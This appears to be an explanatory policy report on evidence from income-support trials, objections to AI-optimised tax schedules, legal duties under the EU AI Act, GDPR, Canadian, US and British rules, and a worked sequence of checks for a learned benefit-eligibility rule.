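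People who received the payments worked less. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, reports reductions in hours of about 1 to 8% for husbands, 12 to 28% for women heading families alone, and anything from almost nothing to 55% for wives. Most husbands did not respond at all. A few stayed out of work for longer. Moffitt also estimated how weekly hours changed with each part of the formula:

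| Change in the scheme | Husbands | Wives | Women heading families alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee rises by $20 a week | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Withdrawal rate rises by 10% | −0.3 | −1.2 | +0.5 |

A planner that assumes one elasticity for everyone would miss these differences. A higher withdrawal rate made the women in the last column work slightly more, probably because they had to make up for the lost income.

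Economists are still revising the results. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, found that random assignment had failed in Seattle and in Gary, Indiana. In New Jersey, the original researchers had analysed only couples who stayed together and kept answering interviews, about half of the families, and only the middle two years of the three-year experiment. Using the fuller data, Riddell and Riddell estimate that women's working hours fell by 32 to 36% in New Jersey and in a similar experiment in Manitoba, Canada. Economists had usually concluded that neither experiment had a significant effect.

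Couples who received the payments in Manitoba also reported more happiness, and women were 27% more satisfied with how the housework was shared. Earlier studies had not looked for these benefits. An objective such as equality times productivity would count the lost working hours but not the benefits.

### Finland's basic income trial

Finland's trial raised the gain from taking a job without changing people's income while out of work, whereas the American experiments had changed both together. *Removing welfare traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) describes how the government picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and replaced their minimum unemployment benefit with a basic income of the same size. They no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the basic income if they found one. The share of a full-time wage that they lost to tax and reduced benefits therefore fell by 23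 percentage points, which is worth €460 a month on a wage of €2,000.

In the first year of Finland's basic income experiment, the number of days recipients worked did not change significantly. According to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*, they worked six days more than the comparison group in the second year, but by then the government had introduced new sanctions for unemployed people, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income.

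The trial suggests that a simulation in which people respond strongly to incentives would be wrong about these people, at least in the short run. It provides little evidence about people who already have jobs or about high earners, whose responses largely determine the best top rate.

### What such trials cannot test

People may respond differently to a temporary scheme than to a permanent one. They might take time off while the payments last, or keep a job they would leave if the income were permanent. In the Seattle and Denver trials, families enrolled for five years responded substantially more than those enrolled for three, which suggests that short trials underestimate the response to a permanent scheme.

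Drop-out can also distort the results. In New Jersey the number of participants fell from 1,216 to 983, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024). If families with high earnings leave because they receive little, those who remain will seem to work less than the original group did. People also had a reason to hide earnings. In Gary, Moffitt reports, under-reporting of income by those receiving payments made work among women heading families appear to fall by 28%, when the actual fall was probably closer to 9%. A government could reduce both problems today by using employers' reports to track everyone's earnings, including those of people who leave.

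An ordinary trial enrolls a few thousand scattered families, too few to change a country's wages or prices, so it would miss knock-on effects like the fall in wood prices in the AI Economist. In Manitoba, researchers made all low-income families in one town, Dauphin, eligible, so effects on the whole town could appear. But there was no randomly chosen town to compare it with. Assigning many towns at random would fix this but cost much more, and people could still commute or move between towns.

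Detecting a small improvement requires a large trial. Suppose a learned schedule would raise average earnings by 2%, and the standard deviation of earnings equals the average. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The largest American experiment had about 4,800 participants. Using people's past earnings in the analysis could reduce the number needed, but probably not to the size of the old experiments.

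The trials also mostly offered people money. A full tax schedule makes some people pay more, and few would volunteer for that group. If the government assigns people by lot without their consent, two people with the same income will owe different amounts of tax, which is hard to justify to the one who owes more. The government could compensate that person with a fixed sum based on last year's income. It should not refund the actual extra tax, because that would cancel the incentive it is trying to test. A legislature would still have to authorise the unequal treatment and decide when it ends.

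### When optimisation works as intended

A schedule might pass all these tests and still be objectionable. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber's account of how modern states replace tradition and personal judgement with the most efficient means to a given end. They imagine a country that agrees to reduce economic inequality and lets a program set its taxes. Officials define the goal, choose which parts of the tax code the program may change and give it data on citizens' incomes, behaviour and attitudes. The program then tries out taxes on the population and keeps adjusting them.

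They argue that this would have three costs even if inequality fell as planned:

- The program would pursue equality at the expense of values outside its goal, such as individual freedom.
- It would treat citizens as experimental subjects and override their own sense of what they owe one another.
- It would learn to shape what people want, and so begin to influence the ends that people were supposed to choose for it.

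Correcting errors would not remove these drawbacks, because errors do not cause them. Mökander and Schroeder think that demands for transparency and accountability could make them worse, since such demands are part of the same effort to make government calculable. But they concede that officials would have to state the goal explicitly, which would let the public argue about it.

Legislators can choose the objective and then vote on the schedule, which largely answers the first objection if the schedule is fixed. They can ask for several schedules trained on different objectives, set a maximum rate or change a bracket by hand. They can also reject the whole schedule for a reason that no formula includes.

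The reply is weaker if legislators see only one schedule, because whoever chose its objective has already made most of the decision. Stating the objective can also make agreement harder. Two parties can both vote for a 40% rate, one to reduce inequality and the other to pay off debt, but they may never agree on a formula that ranks those goals.

The objection about citizens' obligations is harder to judge. Mökander and Schroeder themselves describe Sweden's tax system as highly automated, and cite research that people are more inclined to obey the law and trust institutions when rules are clear and consistently applied. Automation therefore need not weaken people's sense of obligation, though a schedule with a peak in the middle that nobody can explain might.

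Their third objection applies mainly to a program that keeps experimenting. A schedule that a legislature enacts once can influence behaviour, as every tax does, but it does not keep learning how to change people's preferences.

### Rates that update themselves or differ by person

In most democracies, a tax needs the legislature's consent. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to raise money without Parliament's approval, and the US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Article 34 of the French constitution requires legislation to set the base, rate and collection method of every tax. A fixed learned schedule can meet such a requirement because its brackets and rates fit on one page, so legislators can know exactly what they are enacting even if they don't understand how a program found it.

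If a law authorised a learning program to update tax rates, nobody could read the law and work out what tax they would owe in three years. The technical reason for updating, according to Karten and colleagues, is that people's responsiveness changes when the rates change, so the best rate has to be recalculated. Legislatures already accept some automatic changes. The United States, for instance, adjusts its income tax brackets for inflation every year, but Congress wrote that formula, and anyone with the price index can check the result.

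Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know a program is learning from them may also change their behaviour to influence how it updates the rule. In the earlier example of Saez's formula, an elasticity of 0.25 gave a top rate of 70.6%. If high earners shifted enough income between years to make their elasticity look like 0.5, the rate would fall to 54.5%. They would need to bear the cost of shifting income only while the program was measuring them.

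It is safer to let the program propose a new schedule each year, publish it with a fresh microsimulation and require a vote before it takes effect. The government would respond to changes more slowly, but people would know their rates before they earned the money.

Taxes already differ between people with the same income, for example because one has children, but legislators write these differences into law and everyone in the same category is treated the same. A learned tax could go much further and charge each person according to a prediction of how they would respond to it. Applied separately to two groups of surgeons, the same formula would set a top rate of 54.5% for those with an elasticity of 0.5 and 85.7% for those with an elasticity of 0.1. The second group might be people who cannot move or cut their hours because they care for a sick parent. Taxing them more would be efficient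 by the program's measure, but it would violate horizontal equity, and they would have no published rate to check their bills against. A legislature that wants to tax people differently should therefore name the permitted categories in the law and bar the program from using others.

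## What the law requires before such a system is used

A legislature normally has to approve a new tax schedule, but an agency can often introduce an eligibility rule or a risk score on its own authority. Data protection law, newer laws on AI and governments' internal rules limit what the agency can do. Two hypothetical systems illustrate the scope of these limits. The first is a rule, learned from past cases, that predicts whether an applicant qualifies for a housing benefit, and a caseworker confirms each result. The second is a learned score that ranks income tax returns by expected unpaid tax so that officials can choose which to audit.

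### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of these systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. These uses are included, according to *Recital 58*, because people who need such benefits usually depend on them and have little power against the authority.

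The housing rule falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give housing benefits as an example and state that a human reviewer does not change the classification. They also treat programs that flag benefit applications for an investigator as high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment, so models like Amsterdam's would be covered. The Act exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as the housing rule does.

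The tax score is probably not on the list. The guidelines do not treat tax relief as a benefit, and they exclude non-punitive compliance checks by tax authorities. The score could become high-risk if an authority used it to look for criminal tax fraud, because the Act covers profiling in criminal investigations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

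Whether the Act's high-risk safeguards apply depends on the legal form of the payment. If a government gives parents €2,000 a year as a childcare benefit, a model that checks their claims will need the safeguards. If it gives them the same amount as a reduction in income tax, the model apparently will not, although losing the money would hurt the family just as much. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Michigan's logic trees.

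### What the agency must do

The developer of the housing rule, which may be the agency itself, must identify the risks and examine the training data for bias. It must design the rule so that staff can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Before launch, it must test the rule against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. It then certifies its own compliance, because the Act does not require outside approval for benefit systems. The agency must assign oversight of the rule to people with the training and authority to do it.

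Before first use, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. The agency must send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. The assessment does not have to include an error rate, so an agency could carefully describe the risk of wrongful refusals without checking a random sample of cases to count them.

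The agency must then register its use of the rule in an EU database, which the public should be able to search for free, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The entry includes a summary of the rights assessment. For law enforcement systems, such as a score for finding criminal tax fraud, the entry goes in a section the public cannot see.

The right to an explanation applies only after a decision has been made. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person harmed by the decision can ask the agency what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* limits this right to decisions based mainly on the system's output, so an agency might avoid giving an explanation by arguing that its caseworkers relied mainly on other evidence.

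The Act also has a separate route, with stricter outside control, for testing a high-risk system in real conditions before launch. The market surveillance authority must approve the developer's plan, although in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions. Consent protects applicants but makes the test less informative, because people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer for a fraud check.

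### The 2026 postponement

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

Agencies have longer to comply for systems already in use. If an agency launches the housing rule on 1 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. If it launches the rule two days later, the duties apply immediately. An agency that is unsure whether its rule would comply therefore has a reason to launch early.

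The missing standards are a better excuse for not meeting some duties than others. A developer may need a standard to know how accurate or secure a system should be, but an agency does not need one to write down whom its rule might harm.

The registration duty formally applied from August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, and so did the right to an explanation. But the article that defines a high-risk system is among those postponed, so it is unclear whether either provision has any practical effect before December 2027.

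The amendment now allows agencies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in any AI system, under strict conditions. Testing the tax score for bias remains optional, because the amendment states that this permission does not create a duty to test.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both systems. Before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, an agency must carry out a data protection impact assessment. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. The agency does not have to publish the assessment.

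Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A Court of Justice ruling in December 2023 made it much harder to argue that a caseworker's signature takes the housing rule outside the article. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no protection, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision.

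The same reasoning could apply to the housing rule. If caseworkers confirm 99% of its refusals in under a minute each, a court could treat the rule's output as the decision. The agency would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects applicants, for example by letting them contest a refusal before a person. The tax score is a harder case because selection for an audit may not affect someone significantly enough. An audit that holds back a refund for months is more likely to count as a significant effect than a letter asking for one receipt.

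Governments can also authorise automated decisions by law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions tax evasion as a reason to do so. Germany's tax code lets tax offices use automated risk systems to choose which returns officials check. It also requires the offices to pick enough returns at random for a full check and to review the system regularly. The AI Act does not require such random checks, even for high-risk systems. But the German code forbids publishing details of the system if that could undermine fair and lawful taxation, so outsiders cannot easily learn the results of the random checks.

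| EU duty | Housing rule | Tax score | Before use? | Does the public see the result? | Who can stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing | From December 2027 | No | Yes | No | Market surveillance authority |
| Human oversight | From December 2027 | No | Designed before, carried out during use | No | Overseeing staff; market surveillance authority |
| Rights impact assessment | From December 2027 | No | Yes | A summary | Market surveillance authority |
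| Registration | Formally since August 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Market surveillance authority |
| Explanation under the AI Act | Formally since August 2026 | No | No | No, only the person affected | Nobody, through this right alone |
| Data protection assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Data protection authority |
| Limit on solely automated decisions | If staff rely heavily on the output | Only if selection has significant effects | Yes, where a law must authorise it | The authorising law | Data protection authority; courts |

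### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's federal government relies on an internal rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they start using an automated system. The directive covers both hand-written and learned rules, so it would have applied to a Canadian system like Robodebt. It does not bind the provinces, which run most housing support.

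The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department reduces that risk, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's impact level. Staff complete the questionnaire when they begin designing the system and again before launch.

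| Level | Score | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one reviewer | The system may | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one reviewer | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two reviewers | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a federal department scores the housing rule as follows. The maximums are the real ones and the scores are assumed.

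| Area | Maximum | Housing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 98 |

The raw score is 58%, or Level III, so a person must make every final decision. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, a deduction lowers its score to 83.3 points, or 49%. That puts the housing rule at Level II, and the department may use it to refuse applicants without a person deciding. With 61 points, the department would get no deduction, and a person would still have to make every final decision.

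The scoring is also open to question. Data counts for slightly more than impact, and a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get only 31% from those answers, which is Level II. Under the instructions, staff who don't know an answer choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never measured how its rule affects disabled applicants could therefore get a lower risk score than one that has measured it and found a problem. It would be safer to choose the highest score for any unknown risk.

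The directive probably covers the tax score as well. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to systems that make or support decisions that could affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government has also published an assessment of a learned model that chooses which employment insurance cases officers should handle first. The tax score would likewise prioritise cases without deciding them.

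### The United States: a federal memo and a few state laws

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the current rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, a person's rights, privacy, or access to housing or government services. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to bring each system into compliance or stop using it.

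An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the White House and publish a summary. The second ground is broad, and the officer who judges it works for the agency that wants to use the system. The memo also exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices, although a pilot like Amsterdam's can lead to investigations of real people.

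The memo binds only federal agencies. It would not cover the housing rule, because local housing authorities run the main American rent assistance program, though with federal money. Nor would it bind the states, which run Medicaid and SNAP. It does bind the IRS, but IRS officials would decide whether the tax score is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The result is nearly the reverse of the EU's, where the housing rule is high-risk and the tax score probably is not.

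The federal Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 protects some benefit recipients in the states. Agencies that compare federal records with benefit records generally may not cut someone's benefit because of a match until they have independently verified the information, notified the person and allowed time to contest it. Robodebt would not have met these requirements. But the law excludes matching for tax administration, and it requires agencies to verify the matched facts rather than a model's prediction from them.

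A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to publish an inventory of their AI systems and to assess each system before using it, to make sure it will not cause unlawful discrimination. The law would cover both invented systems if state agencies ran them, but the agencies assess their own systems. In states without such a law, people depend mostly on general rights such as due process, which courts usually enforce after the harm has happened.

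### Britain: a register and looser rules on automation

British government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. A record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. This requirement is government policy rather than statute, and it does not bind local councils, many of which still administer Housing Benefit. Nobody has to approve a tool before its record appears. Departments can also withhold details that would help people evade checks, so a full record of the tax score is unlikely.

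The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Previously, an agency generally needed consent, a contract or a specific legal authorisation to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. It can now do so more freely, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Those limits would often apply to the housing rule, because a disability can affect how much help a tenant gets.

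These safeguards mostly operate after a decision. The Equality Act 2010 provides the stronger check before launch, because it requires public bodies to consider how their policies will affect people with different protected characteristics, such as race, sex and age. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and that the supplier's secrecy did not excuse the breach. The duty also applies to both invented systems, but someone has to learn that a system exists before they can ask a court to enforce the duty.

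| Duty | Housing rule | Tax score | Before use? | Does the public see the result? | Who can stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian impact assessment | If federal | Probably, if federal | Yes | Yes | The department; ministers at Level IV |
| US federal memo | Not if a state or local body runs it | If the IRS calls it high-impact | Yes | Inventory entry and waiver summaries | The agency; the White House |
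| US matching law | If it uses matched federal records | No | Before cutting a benefit | A notice of the matching | The agencies; courts |
| Connecticut law | If a state agency runs it | If a state agency runs it | Yes | Inventory | The agency |
| British register | Central government only | Yes, possibly with gaps | Not necessarily | Yes | Nobody, through the register alone |
| British rules on automated decisions | If no person is meaningfully involved | Only if selection is significant | Partly | No | Information Commissioner; courts |
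| British equality duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Courts |

### Whether agencies comply

Public registers have been badly incomplete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government, only 5% of which were in the national algorithm register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Britain's register has since grown, but it had only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after it became compulsory for departments, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

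American inventories had similar gaps. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 federal agencies with AI uses to list had given incomplete or inaccurate information. An agency that classifies its own systems can avoid a duty by deciding that it doesn't apply. CalMatters reported in 2025 that California had asked nearly 200 state bodies about high-risk automated systems, and all of them said they had none. Yet during the pandemic the state's unemployment agency had used a fraud-scoring tool and stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, more than half of which turned out to be legitimate.

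In Canada, researchers led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government in 2024, when departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools did not make or support decisions about people, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between those figures. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also lists the timing of publication among the directive's problems.

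These counts measure paperwork rather than safety. Amsterdam assessed its welfare model's effects on human rights and registered the model, but still had to abandon it after a live trial. A missing entry matters mainly because it prevents journalists, courts and claimants from asking what the agency tested.

### The burden on useful systems

Critics of such duties argue that they delay systems that could help people. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, excluding human oversight and verification. The 2026 amendment describes the burden as heavier than expected and removes some duplication, for example by letting an agency reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its rights assessment.

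Some of the legal burden falls on tools with modest risks. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application as high-risk, but exempts tools that only translate applications or summarise medical reports. It is odd to regulate such a chatbot more heavily than a score that selects thousands of taxpayers for audit, although a chatbot that misstates the law could cause someone to lose a benefit.

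A stronger objection is that these laws require an agency to assess a learned rule for bias but usually let it leave caseworkers' decisions unmeasured, as most agencies do. If the assessment discourages an agency from replacing biased or inaccurate human judgement, the law may keep a worse process in place. In Dakar, for instance, officials' property valuations were much less accurate than an algorithm's. The AI Act could meet this objection by requiring agencies to measure both the system and the process it replaces.

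Compliance also costs little compared with a failure on the scale of Robodebt. The better argument for reform is that agencies spend effort on forms that omit the most useful numbers. If the European and Canadian assessments required an error rate for each group, measured on a random check sample before launch, they would take more work, but an agency would learn whether its housing rule was good enough to use.

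## A sequence of checks worked through for one new rule

Suppose a government pays a hardship supplement to people whose income and savings are below a legal limit. Each year 200,000 people apply, and 120,000 of them are eligible. Caseworkers in 200 offices now decide the applications using written guidance (the old rule). The agency wants to give them a learned rule, trained on past cases, that predicts whether an applicant qualifies. A caseworker would see each prediction but still make the decision.

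The table shows this rule at each of six stages. The pass marks are examples, and an agency should publish its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | Question | Data | Pass mark | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal audit | Does each step match the statute? | Statute, description of the program, specimen decisions | A legal provision behind every step | Government's central legal office |
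| 2. Random check sample | How often is the rule wrong? | 8,500 past applications, drawn by lot and fully investigated | Exclusion error of at most 8%, and below the caseworkers' | National audit office |
| 3. Distributional check | Who bears the errors? | The same 8,500, by group | Gap between groups under 1.4 percentage points | Equality regulator |
| 4. Shadow run | Does the rule work on live applications? | Three months of applications | Still fewer wrongful refusals than caseworkers make | Head of casework |
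| 5. Staged rollout | Do decisions improve when staff use it? | 10 offices, then 100, with the others on the old rule | Lower exclusion error than in the comparison offices | Independent trial board |
| 6. Full use | Is the rule still good enough? | 2,000 random checks a year | Exclusion error of at most 10%; expiry after three years | National audit office; legislature at renewal |

### The legal audit and the random check sample

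The legal audit comes first because it is cheap and because, as Robodebt showed, accurate arithmetic does not make an unlawful rule lawful. Here the lawyers would probably conclude that a prediction may guide a caseworker but cannot justify a refusal. To refuse an application, the caseworker would have to find that the applicant's income or savings actually exceed the limit.

The agency draws the random check sample from applications it did not use to train the rule. Its investigators see neither the prediction nor the original decision. American unemployment insurance already uses a similar check. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026), states draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims for independent state investigators to check. Including denied claims is essential because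 an agency that checks only payments cannot find exclusion errors.

The notice lists a burden of 10.2 hours, presumably per case. At that rate, 8,500 checks would take 86,700 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people. If the learned rule saved half an hour on every application, it would save 100,000 hours a year, so the test would use up most of the first year's saving. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the average exclusion error to within about two percentage points, but the agency needs the other 7,500 to compare groups.

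### Comparing the rule with caseworkers

Caseworkers also make mistakes, so a new rule should not have to be perfect. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that 9 to 19% of American unemployment benefit denials over ten years were improper. These percentages are shares of denials, and comparing them with a new rule's exclusion error, which is a share of eligible people, can make the rule look much better than it is.

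| | Caseworkers | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applications refused | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Eligible people among them | 12,000 | 9,600 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 15% | 12% |
| Exclusion error | 10% | 8% |

The rule reduces errors by a fifth, but a vendor who compared its 8% error rate with the caseworkers' 15% would appear to have nearly halved them.

Some official error rates include much more than wrongful refusals. The US Department of Agriculture's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national error rate of 43.81% for denials and closures of food assistance cases. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) explains that the measure also counts a correct denial as an error if the notice was unclear. In New Mexico's sample, reviewers found fault with 139 of 811 denials and closures, and attributed 22% of the faults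 to notices. Almost any new rule would look good against a baseline of 43.81%, so the agency should have the same investigators judge the learned rule and the caseworkers on the same applications.

### How many people a group comparison needs

Suppose the rule wrongly refuses 6% of eligible applicants in one group and 8% in another. Both groups meet the 8% pass mark, but people in the second are a third more likely to be wrongly refused. The number of eligible applicants needed in each group to detect this gap is

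*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. With *p*₁ at 0.06 and *p*₂ at 0.08, *n* is about 2,550. Only 60% of applicants are eligible, and investigators cannot know in advance which ones, so they need 4,250 applications from each group, or 8,500 in all. If one group makes up a tenth of applicants, a simple lottery would have to draw 42,500 applications to get 4,250 from that group, so the agency should sample it more heavily.

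Samples designed for other purposes are often far too small. An example report from the U.S. Department of Labor gives an improper denial rate of 11.55% for one type of claim, based on 128 cases, with a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way.

With 2,550 eligible people in each group, an observed gap becomes statistically significant at about 1.4 points, and the pass mark in the table is based on that threshold. A rule with a true gap of two points would still pass one time in five. If an agency made ten independent comparisons, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if no gaps existed. The agency should therefore name the groups in advance and test any suspicious result on a fresh sample.

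### Why the audit must cover the whole process

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts use a commercial search platform to shortlist jobseekers for employers. The audit used data on about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022, and examined seven steps, from the employer's job description to its choice of candidate.

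Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit of the overall result alone would have missed the gaps in shortlisting. Analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women for full-time jobs, compared with 11.9% of men. For jobs with mid-range salaries, the rates were 7.4% and 9.5%. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

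Galdón-Clavell could not establish what caused these gaps. The vendor did not disclose how its platform matched and ranked people, the analysts kept no record of their search terms, and the data did not include qualifications. Data cleaning might even explain the missing older candidates. The audit is therefore good evidence that overall parity can hide disparities, but weak evidence about whether software, staff or employers produced them.

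The same thing could happen with the hardship supplement. Suppose an online form for uploading documents stops 2% of eligible people in one group and 10% in another, and the learned rule then wrongly refuses 6% of the rest in each group. The agency would pay 92% of eligible people in the first group and 85% in the second, but an audit of the rule alone would find no gap. A count of losses at every step, like the one for Togo's phone payments, would reveal it. The agency's contracts with vendors should guarantee access to the records needed for this count.

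### The shadow run

The shadow run tests the rule on current applications, with any gaps and delays in the incoming data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a run for a model that selects people for rental assistance. In September 2022 the researchers used the model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. By the following August, 22 of them had used homelessness services, which matched the accuracy the researchers had expected. The existing process would have selected few of the people on the list.

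That run took a year because the researchers had to wait for the outcome, and nobody got help as a result of being on the list. The researchers also could not tell from it whether rental assistance would have kept the 22 people in their homes, so they planned a randomised trial to find out.

The hardship agency can finish sooner, because investigators can check eligibility now. To learn whether caseworkers or the rule make fewer errors, investigators need to check only a random sample of the applications on which the two disagree. When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those applications do not affect the comparison. A smaller sample of them is still worth checking, because it shows how often both are wrong.

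### The randomised rollout

The learned rule could be more accurate than caseworkers and still not improve their decisions. They might ignore it, as Senegalese tax inspectors often ignored a score, or follow it when it is wrong. Only a trial in which caseworkers use the rule can show whether it improves their decisions.

The trial should randomly assign whole offices, because a caseworker who saw predictions for only some applicants might judge all applicants differently. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual decisions from those that randomise groups of decision-makers. It also lists a stepped-wedge design, in which groups switch to the new method at different times. Once every office has switched, however, none is left for comparison, so the agency should keep some offices on the old rule.

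Assigning offices requires a larger sample because applicants at the same office tend to have similar outcomes. If individuals were assigned by lot, detecting a fall in the exclusion error from 10% to 8% would take about 3,210 eligible applicants on each side. With offices, the agency must multiply that number by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of eligible applicants checked per office and *r* measures how alike they are. If *r* is 0.01 and *m* is 50, each side needs about 4,800 people in 96 offices. Checking 500 people per office would reduce the number of offices to 39 but require more than 19,000 people on each side. It is therefore much cheaper to check a few people in many offices.

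The first step puts 10 offices on the new rule and uses 10 others for comparison. This is enough to reliably detect only a large failure, such as an exclusion error of about 17.5% instead of 10%. At that rate, the 10 offices would wrongly refuse 1,050 people in a year, compared with 21,000 in a national launch. The second step, with 100 offices in each group, is large enough to test for the improvement the agency hopes for.

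*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends registering such a trial's sample size, outcomes and analysis before collecting any data. The registered analysis should include how the researchers will look for different effects on different people. The paper also asks researchers to justify their choice of outcome and to consider collecting new data as well as using what is already available. The hardship agency's records, for example, show payments but not whether a person who was refused fell behind on rent.

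### Full use, appeals and an end date

Even if the rule performs as hoped, it will wrongly refuse 9,600 people a year. If one in ten of them appeals, counting successful appeals will reveal at most 960 of these errors.

Counting only the appeals that reach a tribunal would miss even more of the wrongful refusals. According to the DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, which cover a British disability benefit, the department changed its decision before the hearing in 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards. If the same share applied to the supplement, 432 of the 960 appeals would never reach a tribunal, and the remaining 528 would represent 5.5% of the wrongful refusals.

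Random checks therefore have to continue after launch. A sample of 2,000 applicants a year would include about 1,200 eligible people. Suppose the audit office suspends the rule whenever the measured exclusion error exceeds 10%. If the true rate stayed at 8%, the office would suspend the rule by mistake about once in 200 years. If the true rate rose to 12%, the office would have a 98% chance of detecting the increase within the year.

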